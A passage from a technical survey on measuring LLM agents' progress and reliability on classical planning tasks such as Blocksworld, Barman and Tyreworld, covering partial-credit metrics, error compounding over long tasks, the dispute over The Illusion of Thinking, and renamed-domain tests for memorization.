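- **Stuck after a right start:** the agent puts C on the table and then tries four forbidden actions.

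The last two runs end in the same state, with all three blocks on the table.

| Measure | Stuck after a wrong start | Repairing a wrong start | Stuck after a right start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress rate | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Share of goal conditions at the end | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Required intermediate facts reached | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Distance to the goal | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Path-weighted progress | 50% | 25% | 0% |
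| Regret area | 0% | 57% | 0% |

**Final-state credit** is the share of goal conditions that hold when the run stops. It is no harder to calculate than the progress rate, and it has the practical use of showing what the agent left behind. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) uses this approach for long computer tasks, with an average of 27 checks per task. Its best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% partial credit, or about 43% on the tasks it didn't complete. In the anomaly, however, final-state credit still favours the agent that is furthest from the goal. It can also lower an agent's score for running out of steps in the middle of a necessary repair.

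**Landmarks** are facts that hold at some point in every valid plan. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes a planner that uses them to guide its search, and an evaluator could also give credit for reaching them. By definition, they include every fact in the starting state and the goal. In the anomaly, seven landmarks are false at the start: the hand holds C, A is clear, C is on the table, the hand holds B, B is on C, the hand holds A, and A is on B.

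The correct plan reaches three of these in its first two actions, while the wrong start reaches two. Counting landmarks therefore ranks the two starts correctly, although the wrong start still earns some credit. In Barman, an agent could earn credit for filling the shaker and for shaking it. If the agent can use either of two glasses, neither glass is essential, but LAMA can also handle landmarks that require at least one of several facts to hold.

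A simple count of landmarks still does not account for reversals. In the table, the agent that repairs a wrong start has reached two more landmarks than the agent that started correctly, although both end in the same state. One of the repairing agent's five landmarks is having B on C, which it will have to achieve again. Landmarks are best for showing which necessary stages an agent has been through.

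They can also take a lot of computation to find. *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) notes that finding and ordering all of them is PSPACE-complete, as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. Most programs therefore find only some of them, so two evaluators using different programs could give the same run different scores.

**Distance to the goal** measures how much work is left, which is what readers are most likely to expect from a "progress" score. It correctly gives the last two runs the same result and shows that the first is the furthest from finishing. In Barman, it would also separate an agent with one action left from an agent that has a ruined shaker and can no longer reach the goal.

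Evaluators can turn the distance to the goal into a percentage by subtracting the current distance from the starting distance and dividing by the starting distance. A wrong start that increases the distance from 6 to 8 then scores (6 − 8)/6, or −33%. *MileGPO* (2026), a method for training agents, uses the reduction in distance as part of its reward for individual steps, together with success and failure rates.

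The main drawback is that a planner has to solve a new problem for each state. On AgentBoard's planning tasks, one model's actions could produce up to 1,800 states (60 × 30). Solving these problems may be manageable for small tasks, and evaluators can do it afterwards by replaying a log of the agent's actions. For large Blocksworld tasks, evaluators may have to accept a plan that isn't the shortest, and its length is only an upper limit on the distance to the goal.

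A short distance also doesn't mean the agent is likely to finish. An agent that has learned the routine for changing a tyre may find 15 more actions in Tyreworld easier than six in Blocksworld. And the measure doesn't account for the value of unfinished work, such as the two good cocktails beside a ruined shaker.

**Measures of regression** record when an agent loses ground. *MOST* (2026), a study of robots doing long kitchen tasks, lowers the score whenever a completed milestone stops being true. It then calculates several measures from the resulting curve. Two of them are:

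- path-weighted progress = (highest score)² / (total of all rises and falls in the score)
- regret area = the average gap between the current score and the best score so far, divided by the highest score

If a run's score starts at 0 and never falls, its path-weighted progress equals its highest score and its regret area is zero. In the anomaly, the correct plan has a path-weighted progress of 100%. The ten-action run that starts by putting B on C also succeeds, but its path-weighted progress is only 50% because its score rises to 0.5, falls to 0 and then rises to 1. Its regret area is 23%.

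Such losses also occur in the robot tests. On a task that involved portioning hot dogs, MOST's robot averaged 65.4% progress at its best point, but its path-weighted progress was 27.1%.

These measures show whether an agent kept what it had achieved, but not whether it was right to do so. In the table, the agent that repairs its wrong start ends four actions closer to the goal than the agent that leaves its mistake in place, but it does worse on both measures because they penalize the repair instead of the mistake.

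The work needed to measure progress depends on how easily evaluators can observe the state. In a PDDL world or a simulated kitchen, a program can read it directly. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), from which *MOST* adapted its measures, uses a trained model to estimate progress from video, so the model's errors can look like the robot's. For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), Gan, He and colleagues had people review web agents' actions and screenshots. Their step-by-step scores can be negative, for example when an agent overwrites a correct entry in a form, but human review takes far more labour than checking a list of facts.

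For offline plans, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) reports a simpler measure, the share of a plan's actions that a program can carry out. This is easy to compute and shows how well a model follows the rules, but like the share of valid actions in online tests, it doesn't measure progress towards the goal.

Tyreworld is difficult for any measure that penalizes regression, because every valid plan must break five goal conditions and then restore them. If all eight conditions count, the five losses, five restorations and three new achievements add up to 13 changes of one eighth each, so even a perfect agent scores at most 8/13, or 62%, on path-weighted progress. The 19-action plan has a regret area of 21%, almost as high as that of the bungled run in the anomaly. Evaluators could correct for this by comparing each run with the minimum regression a valid plan requires,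 but they would need a planner to find that minimum.

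## What makes a task long, and what makes it hard

Papers on agents often call a task "long-horizon", which can mean at least four things: the fewest actions that would solve it, the number an agent actually takes, the amount of text the model has to use, and how far ahead an early choice matters. These can differ widely within a single task, and the number of actions alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

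### Four kinds of length

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) distinguish the fewest actions a task needs from the number an agent takes. A simple task does not become long because an agent keeps failing at one part and uses 50 actions. In Blocksworld, the Sussman anomaly needs at least six actions, but an agent that starts by stacking B on C takes ten.

The text an agent has to read can grow independently of both numbers. An agent that writes a paragraph of thoughts before each action has far more to read by its sixth action than one that writes only commands. How much of that text the agent needs also varies. In AgentBoard's Blocksworld, the latest observation contains the whole state, so the agent can ignore most of its history. If observations report only the latest change, the agent may need a fact from 50 actions earlier.

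A task can also be hard because it requires foresight. A Barman robot that pours the wrong second ingredient into its only shaker at step 6 may not discover the problem until it tries to shake the mixture at step 9. In Mystery, where trucks cannot refuel, the effects of a mistake can take many more actions to appear.

With 20 balls, the shortest Gripper plan has 59 actions, almost ten times as many as the Sussman anomaly. Yet each decision is easy, because the balls can go in any order and no delivery interferes with another. Crossing once with an empty gripper adds at most two moves. In the anomaly, the agent has to pass up an obvious action at the start because of a goal condition it will reach only at the end.

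Much of a task's difficulty depends on the agent's method. An agent that puts every misplaced block on the table and then builds upwards can solve a large Blocksworld task almost as routinely as a Gripper task. Familiar routines may also explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in Tyreworld than in Blocksworld in Zhu and colleagues' tests, even though the Tyreworld plans were longer.

### How small errors add up

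Suppose a model writes a plan of n actions, gets each action right with probability p regardless of what happened before, and cannot repair a mistake. The chance that all n actions are right is pⁿ.

| Steps | Success if p = 0.99 | Success if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81.8% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% |

A model with 99% accuracy per step would complete a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it would succeed more than a third of the time.

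Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to work out how long a task can be before success falls to a chosen level s. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln s / ln p.

For a 50% success rate, the task length H is 69 steps when per-step accuracy is 99% and 693 steps when it is 99.9%. That gain of 0.9 percentage points would look tiny on a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long.

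Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to 170 software, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks from the research organisation METR, measuring each task's length by the time a person needs. If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person, doubling the task's length squares the agent's success rate. The agent should then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those on which it succeeds 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's own analysis, found a ratio between a quarter and a sixth, so the constant-risk model fits only roughly.

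A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce such a mismatch. Suppose an agent has 99.9% accuracy per step on half its tasks and 95% on the rest. It solves 67% of 20-step tasks. Extrapolating with a single error rate predicts 13% success at 100 steps, but the actual rate is 46%, almost all of it from the easy half. The agent seems to become more reliable over longer tasks, although its accuracy within each task never changes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that when success declines slowly with task length, the curve alone cannot show whether errors within each task become rarer, stay equally common or become more frequent.

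### Does accuracy stay constant?

To measure this directly, Sinha and colleagues removed the planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs when it had to answer without thinking first.

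Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did on turn 100. A model therefore tends to make more mistakes when its history already contains its own mistakes. This is one possible reason the plain agent in the HiAgent study produced fewer executable actions late in its runs.

By contrast, Qwen3's reasoning versions, which produce a long working-out before they answer, had stable accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. A separate test measured how many steps of addition models could complete in one turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's accuracy was constant, it made roughly one error in 10,000 steps. But a model can add numbers in any order, whereas it has to carry out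 most Blocksworld plans in sequence.

Making a task longer can also make its early steps harder. In four experiments, Zhao asked two open-weight reasoning models for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. Accuracy on the steps common to both versions was lower in the longer version every time. Longer lists in the prompt seem to be the largest cause, but they account for only about half of the drop on one of the models. With the lists held fixed, asking for more steps also lowered that model's accuracy but made little difference to the other's.

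### SokoBench: counting along a corridor

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to a corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The player only has to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal.

The test used corridors 5 to 100 squares long, in steps of five, each in four orientations. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B had to write the complete list of moves, with eight attempts at each map and a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt. A plan counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

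Accuracy declined once the solution needed more than about 25 moves and was close to zero in the longest corridors. The models failed mostly by miscounting. In many of the long corridors, they also repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens. A constant chance of miscounting at each square would explain a steady decline, but not GPT-5-mini's unusually good performance at a length of around 50. Monti and colleagues suspect that it had memorized something similar.

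They also let GPT-5-mini describe the corridor in PDDL and pass the description to a classical planner, which helped only modestly. The PDDL contained syntax errors in seven of 320 runs, but the model often described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner solved the wrong task.

In the published version, Monti and colleagues attribute the decline to errors that build up when a model writes the whole answer in one pass. This is a better description than the one in the preprint's summary, which goes too far in calling the decline evidence of "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". The corridor offers no alternative routes to compare, and an online agent could push the box and check its position after each move, without counting.

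### A few hard steps

The formula pⁿ also assumes that every step is equally hard. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this assumption on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle played on a row with n red pieces on one side, n blue pieces on the other and one gap between them. The two colours have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

Pushkin and Abbé supplied the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a separate call that showed only the current position. This keeps old mistakes out of the prompt, but the model never goes back to correct one. The error rate was almost zero on most steps, but on a few it exceeded 50% for o4-mini and GPT-5.2 in the larger puzzles. Different models tended to struggle with different steps.

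Voting can't solve this problem, because one step that the model usually gets wrong can ruin a plan with hundreds of easy steps. Taking the most common of many answers makes a step almost certain to be right if the model gets it right 90% of the time, but almost certain to be wrong if the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

The LEAD method starts by sampling several answers for the next move. If they all agree, it accepts the move. Otherwise, the model writes out eight-step continuations from the current position and the previous one. LEAD discards any continuation that conflicts with moves already made and uses the rest to vote on the current move. Looking further ahead can reveal that a move leads to trouble. The table gives GPT-5.2's success rates over 50 runs.

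| Pieces per side | Moves | One call per move (%) | With voting (%) | LEAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 288-move puzzle almost every time but never solved the 255-move one. A model with a constant error rate could not produce this pattern. The pattern is also a reason not to describe an agent's limit as a single number of steps.

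*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) similarly argues that a few key tokens account for most of the risk of error in text, and that their number grows more slowly than the text's length, so success should fall much more slowly than pⁿ. In planning, how quickly the number of risky steps grows depends on the domain. Adding balls to Gripper mostly adds routine steps, while adding blocks to Blocksworld can create new choices about which block to move first.

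### Mistakes an agent can repair

The calculation changes even more when an agent can recover from mistakes. In Blocksworld, an agent can undo any action. Suppose each action takes it one step closer to the goal with probability p and one step further away otherwise. On average, it gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 steps per action, so a task that starts n steps from the goal takes n / (2p − 1) actions on average.

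With p = 0.9 and n = 100, that comes to 125 actions. Without recovery, the chance of completing the same task would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. An agent with the same accuracy per step can therefore be almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, depending on whether the environment allows repairs and the step limit leaves room for them.

The agent also has to notice when something has gone wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from errors in their own working two to three times as often as ordinary models on benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, but ordinary models recovered more often on a set of logic questions.

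Training can improve a model's ability to recover from mistakes. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained a model on failed attempts as well as correct plans, teaching it to return to the last point from which it could still succeed. They tested it on 2,740 Blocksworld tasks with plans of up to 42 actions, although the training tasks needed at most 16. Its success rate was 13 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only on correct plans.

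### Early choices with late costs

Some mistakes look like progress when the agent makes them. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call these mistakes *myopic traps*. They studied the traps mainly with LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, using questions that a model answers by following links between facts in a database. Every question had a valid path to the answer.

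Three agents chose links in different ways. The greedy agent took the link with the best immediate score, the beam-search agent kept several high-scoring paths open, and the lookahead agent tried out possible continuations before choosing. As the required path grew longer, accuracy fell fastest for the greedy agent and slowest for the lookahead agent. Beam search helped only a little. The greedy and beam-search agents often fell into a trap at the first decision and rarely recovered.

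In another test, Wang, Wu and colleagues forced the three agents' first choice. The differences between the agents disappeared when all of them started correctly, and all of them failed when they started with a trap. This is good evidence that the first choice caused much of the gap, although the second result is less surprising because the researchers had selected traps that led to poor regions of the database.

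Their broader conclusion, that reasoning is not planning, depends on their definition of reasoning as choosing the action with the best immediate score. A model that works through the consequences before acting doesn't fit this definition. The harm done by a myopic choice also depends on the domain. In the Sussman anomaly, stacking B on C first is a myopic trap because it immediately meets half the goal conditions, but the agent can recover with four extra actions. With a limit of eight steps, the same choice would prevent the agent from reaching the goal.

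### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple researchers in June 2025, tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles, each at increasing sizes: Checkers Jumping, a version of Blocksworld, Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. Many readers took its results as proof that language models cannot reason. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.

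Accuracy fell to almost zero in every puzzle beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models began to use fewer reasoning tokens, even though they had plenty left. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping barely helped.

The blocks puzzle differed from the usual PDDL domain. It had no hand and only three places for stacks, so a model couldn't spread all the blocks over the table. The model had to combine two stacks into one, alternating between their blocks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 44% of attempts with four blocks and almost none with 30.

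Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the researchers had counted River Crossing cases with six or more pairs as failures, even though these have no solution if the boat holds three people. They had also asked for the shortest solution to the blocks puzzle but accepted any valid one, which is easier to find. Lawsen argued that the models understood the Tower of Hanoi method but stopped writing because the answers were too long. When he asked for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly, though he ran only a few trials.

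Lawsen later called the comment a joke and said that it contained errors, according to The Decoder. The objection about impossible puzzles is still correct, but the one about length is much weaker. The collapse began at around eight disks, where the 255 moves need only about 2,600 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. At that rate, the answer would not exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens until 13 disks, which need about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues reply in their revised paper that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40 or 50, which shortening the answer alone would not explain.

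The program is evidence that the models could state a well-known algorithm, perhaps from memory, but not that they could carry out hundreds of moves themselves, which is what Apple's test measured.

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues drop River Crossing with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They note that the models failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time. They suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

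Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for Tower of Hanoi solutions a few moves at a time, so each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

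As with Gripper and Blocksworld, the longer task is easier, because the large puzzle has a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is across. That takes 197 crossings, but each actor always stays with their own agent. The routine doesn't work with a boat for three, so the model has to search.

Reasoning models from early 2025 made mistakes on solvable puzzles well within their output limits, and did worse as most of these puzzles grew. That finding has held up, but the paper's results for large River Crossing puzzles have not. Later results also count against its suggestion of "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The models it tested collapsed on Checkers Jumping at 24 moves. With LEAD, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 80% of its attempts at 323 moves, although it was given the strategy and the work was split into many calls. Newer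 models have also written valid Blocksworld plans with more than a thousand actions in a single answer.

### What 30 steps can reveal about 300

Suppose an agent solves 54 of 60 tasks that each need 30 actions, and any mistake fails the task. If a 300-step task is like ten of these in a row, its expected success rate is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. But with only 60 tasks, the 95% interval for the short-task success rate is 80% to 95%, which implies a range of 10% to 62% for the long tasks. Even a perfect score on the 60 short tasks would be consistent with a success rate of about 60% at 300 steps.

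Predictions about longer tasks are even less precise when a test lets the agent repair its mistakes, because the accuracy of each step can't be worked out from the success rate. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes might do almost as well at 300 steps as at 30, given enough time. Another might succeed at 30 steps only because its history is still short and contains few errors.

Failing a short test is often more informative than passing one, since an agent that can't manage 30 dependent actions will usually struggle with 300 of the same kind. But if the step limit is tight, an agent capable of long tasks may fail just because it wastes a few moves.

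Real work also differs from planning problems in ways that adding steps doesn't change. METR found that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information themselves. Planning domains usually provide clear feedback and all the relevant facts, so an agent can score well on them and still have this weakness.

Evaluators can partly check whether results on short tasks extrapolate to long ones by testing agents in one domain at several lengths. In Gripper, moving ten balls requires 29 actions and moving 100 requires 299. If an agent makes more mistakes in its first 29 actions with 100 balls than with ten, the short test overstates its reliability on the long one. A third version could list 100 balls but require the agent to move only ten, which would show how much of the difference comes from the longer description.

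## Familiar names and remembered tasks

A task can also be easy for a model because parts of it are familiar. The word "unstack" suggests what an action does before the model reads any rules, and a well-known task may have appeared in its training data. Researchers test how much this helps by replacing the names and generating new tasks. GPT-4 could solve almost no tasks once the names had changed, but the best models of 2026 solve only a few fewer than they do with the original names.

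### How a model can avoid working a task out

A Blocksworld prompt usually states that the hand can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. A model trained on descriptions of toy bricks may follow this rule without using the prompt. Names may help even more in Tyreworld, because car manuals say to loosen the nuts before raising the wheel off the ground. Cocktail recipes are less useful in Barman, because they don't mention that the robot needs an empty hand to shake, or that a used glass still counts as dirty after it is emptied.

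A model may also remember a published task along with its solution. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data *contamination*. In a 2023 post for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, compared this to a job interview. A candidate who has studied a bank of interview questions can give a clever answer from memory, and the interviewer can't easily tell.

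A model could instead remember a general method for the domain, such as putting every misplaced block on the table and then building upwards. This is more useful than a remembered solution because it works for any Blocksworld task, but the model still has to apply it correctly to each arrangement of blocks.

New tasks prevent a model from copying an old solution, but a general method for solving the domain still works. New names remove the everyday meanings of the words and make that method harder to find. With both changes, a model that recognizes the structure of the rules can still use what it knows about the domain.

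### Renaming an action

Researchers call the replacement of names *obfuscation*. This is the usual Blocksworld action for picking up a block from the table:

```
(:action pickup
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

In Mystery Blocksworld, a renamed version that Valmeekam and colleagues used in 2023, it becomes:

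```
(:action attack
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (province ?x) (planet ?x) (harmony))
  :effect (and (pain ?x)
               (not (province ?x)) (not (planet ?x)) (not (harmony))))
```

The names are now misleading, but the logic is the same. Another version uses random strings of letters and digits, which have no meaning.

Renaming does not affect a classical planner, because the planner checks only whether two names match. Before applying "attack" to an object, it checks the current state for the three required facts, just as it would before applying "pick up" to a block. If r replaces each name with a different new one, then γ(r(s), r(a)) = r(γ(s, a)), which means that renaming a state and an action and then carrying out the action gives the same result as carrying out the action and then renaming. Every valid plan therefore has a renamed counterpart of the same length.

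Drew McDermott, one of PDDL's designers, introduced disguised domains in the 1998 competition to check that planners did not depend on knowledge of particular domains. One of these domains was Mystery, in which trucks cannot refuel. Mystery Blocksworld takes its name from Mystery but has different rules.

Renaming removes the hints that familiar names give a language model, but it also makes the text harder to read. Words like "attack" and "harmony" bring in unrelated associations, and random strings are easy to miscopy. A lower score after renaming therefore shows that the names mattered, but the cause could be the lost hints, the harder text, or both.

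### PlanBench and the early models

PlanBench, which Valmeekam introduced in 2022, includes both kinds of renaming. It has about 26,250 prompts and eight kinds of test. One requires a plan, and another requires an optimal plan. The rest test related skills, such as checking a plan, predicting its effects, or replanning after an unexpected change.

In February 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues reported that InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, solved seven of 600 tasks with misleading names, while GPT-3 solved none. Both models already did so poorly in ordinary Blocksworld that renaming could not lower their scores much. The comparison is more informative for GPT-4. The table shows how many of 600 tasks it solved in the later 2023 study, with prompts in English or PDDL.

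| Prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, one example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, one example that tracks the state | 214 | 54 | – |
| PDDL, no example | 106 | 3 | – |
| PDDL, one example | 75 | 17 | – |

An example showing the state before and after each action raised the score with misleading names to 54, but this was still a quarter of the ordinary score. Error messages from the validator VAL did not close the gap either. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds of this feedback on 50 tasks it had failed in each version. It then solved 41 of the ordinary tasks but only five of those with misleading names.

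They concluded that the model's occasional successes probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning should still work after the names change. The evidence is strong for GPT-4, since a model that can solve 210 tasks by following the stated rules should still solve more than one when only the words change.

In the same study, 50 people each tried one ordinary Blocksworld task. Of these, 39 found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were the shortest possible. None of the participants tried the renamed tasks, where people would probably make more mistakes too, so the study does not show how much a model's score could drop on those tasks even if it were reasoning.

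A smaller experiment changed the names gradually. For Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, the test subject was Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024. They gave it the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, each time replacing a larger share of the action and fact names with meaningless ones:

| Names replaced | Tasks solved (of 40) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27 |
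| 25% | 25 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 75% | 15 |
| 100% | 16 |

The shortest plans stayed the same throughout and never exceeded ten actions, so longer plans can't explain the decline. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible. A plan also failed if it used an old name in place of the new one. Some of the new failures may therefore be naming mistakes, which the experiment does not separate from planning mistakes.

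### What changed with o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of PlanBench's 600 tasks in ordinary Blocksworld. The best non-reasoning model in the comparison, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%, and no non-reasoning model reached 5% on tasks with misleading names.

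| Test | Tasks | o1-preview solved (%) | o1-preview's average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 600 | 97.8 | 40 |
| Misleading names | 600 | 52.8 | 83 |
| New random names | 600 | 37.3 | 111 |
| Logistics | 200 | 94.0 | 84 |
| Logistics, new random names | 200 | 52.0 | 167 |

Fast Downward, the classical planner, solved every task in all five sets in little more than a tenth of a second each.

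Because PlanBench's misleading names had been public for two years, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced them with new random strings in case o1 had seen the originals. o1's score fell from 52.8% to 37.3%. Contamination could explain the drop, but so could the switch to random strings or the change in format from English to a full PDDL description.

The 37.3% was still an improvement on GPT-4, which had solved none of its tasks with random names when given no example. The longer times also show that the model could partly make up for the missing meanings by working longer. Besides producing bad plans, it claimed that 11.5% of solvable tasks with random names had no solution, a mistake it did not make with ordinary names.

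Even with ordinary names, o1-preview did poorly on longer tasks. It solved only 26 of 110 new Blocksworld tasks with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions. Most of the tasks it solved needed fewer than 28 actions. The 600 PlanBench tasks need at most 16, so the model's 97.8% score on them was weak evidence of how it would do with plans twice as long.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), which first reported these results, also argues that if an ordinary model can combine several steps, its score should rise sharply when the prompt includes a dictionary translating the strange names back into Blocksworld terms. The model could then translate the task, solve it and translate the plan back. Supplying the dictionary shows whether decoding the names is the main obstacle.

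### Barman and other old competition tasks

In 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* tested nine language models and Fast Downward on 93 published competition tasks from five domains, including Barman and Blocksworld. The models received the PDDL files and had to write a full plan. Fast Downward solved 97.8% of the tasks, while the two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, each solved 63.4%.

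The table shows five of the systems. Its last column compares the average number of executable actions with the average number of actions in the plan.

| System | Barman (of 14) | Blocksworld (of 20) | Barman actions that could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 14 | 20 | 98.7 of 98.7 |
| o1 | 4 | 20 | 44.6 of 78.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 1 | 20 | 20.9 of 99.9 |
| o3-mini | 0 | 20 | 7.6 of 95.9 |
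| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 16 | 10.6 of 96.9 |

All three reasoning models in the table solved every Blocksworld task, and their plans were shorter on average than Fast Downward's. In Barman, most of their plans broke a rule well before the end. Length is one likely reason, since Fast Downward's plans averaged 99 actions in Barman and 27 in Blocksworld. But Barman also requires a model to keep track of dirty glasses, a used shaker and two hands, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gap comes from length.

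The study raises the possibility that the models remembered solutions in the easier domains. The Blocksworld tasks date from 2000, so they had plenty of time to enter the training data. But the Barman tasks date from 2014 and were also public, so if the models had memorized competition solutions in general, they should have done better on them. The models may have seen far more Blocksworld solutions or found Blocksworld easier.

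The same uncertainty applies to an elevator domain in which seven of the nine models solved every task. The study suggests that this domain may be in the training data. But its plans averaged only about ten actions, and a simple routine of collecting passengers and dropping them off is enough to solve the tasks. Both memory and competence would produce high scores on tasks this old and easy.

### New tasks with random names

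Corrêa and colleagues tested whether models' performance depends on remembered tasks or familiar names. Their study, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, first appeared in 2025, and the 2026 version added newer models. They generated 360 tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The Blocksworld tasks had between 5 and 477 blocks.

Each model received the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes, and solved examples from Gripper and Logistics. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not run a planner or a program. The researchers then gave every model the same tasks with all names, including object names, replaced by random strings. VAL checked the plans. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

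| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner when the names were ordinary and three fewer when they were random. Neither difference is large. If two equally good planners were each tested on a separate sample of tasks, their scores would differ by at least 11 about 40% of the time. The result supports the claim that the model rivals the best planners on this test, but not that it beats them.

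After renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer tasks and GPT-5 about 26% fewer. GPT-5's drop shows that it still depended on names, though less than GPT-4, which had lost nearly all its successes on much shorter tasks.

The totals don't show the large differences between domains. The next table gives the 2025 version's results for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and LAMA, a planner set to stop at its first plan. Each arrow goes from the result with ordinary names to the result with random names.

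| Domain | What the agent has to do | LAMA | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange blocks | 28 | 21 → 12 | 21 → 28 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, some gluten-free | 18 | 38 → 33 | 38 → 25 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on a floor | 10 | 10 → 3 | 6 → 5 |
| Miconic | Carry passengers in a lift | 45 | 35 → 28 | 23 → 9 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and send data | 34 | 14 → 10 | 6 → 8 |
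| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked places | 21 | 15 → 7 | 9 → 5 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 45 → 38 | 30 → 39 |
| Transport | Deliver packages | 33 | 27 → 21 | 22 → 27 |

GPT-5 solved 205 tasks across the eight domains, and LAMA solved 204. In Childsnack and Spanner, GPT-5 solved 83 of the 90 tasks and LAMA solved 33. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 and GPT-5 solved 122. A different choice of domains could therefore have put either one clearly ahead.

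In Spanner, the agent walks along a one-way path to a gate, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. A language model can beat a planner here without searching better, because the agent only has to pick up every spanner on the way. The planner LAMA relies partly on estimates that ignore the negative effects of actions. These estimates assume that one spanner can tighten every nut, so they don't get worse when the agent leaves the others behind. GPT-5 solved 38 of the 45 Spanner tasks even with random names, which suggests that it could find or recall the rule without the word "spanner".

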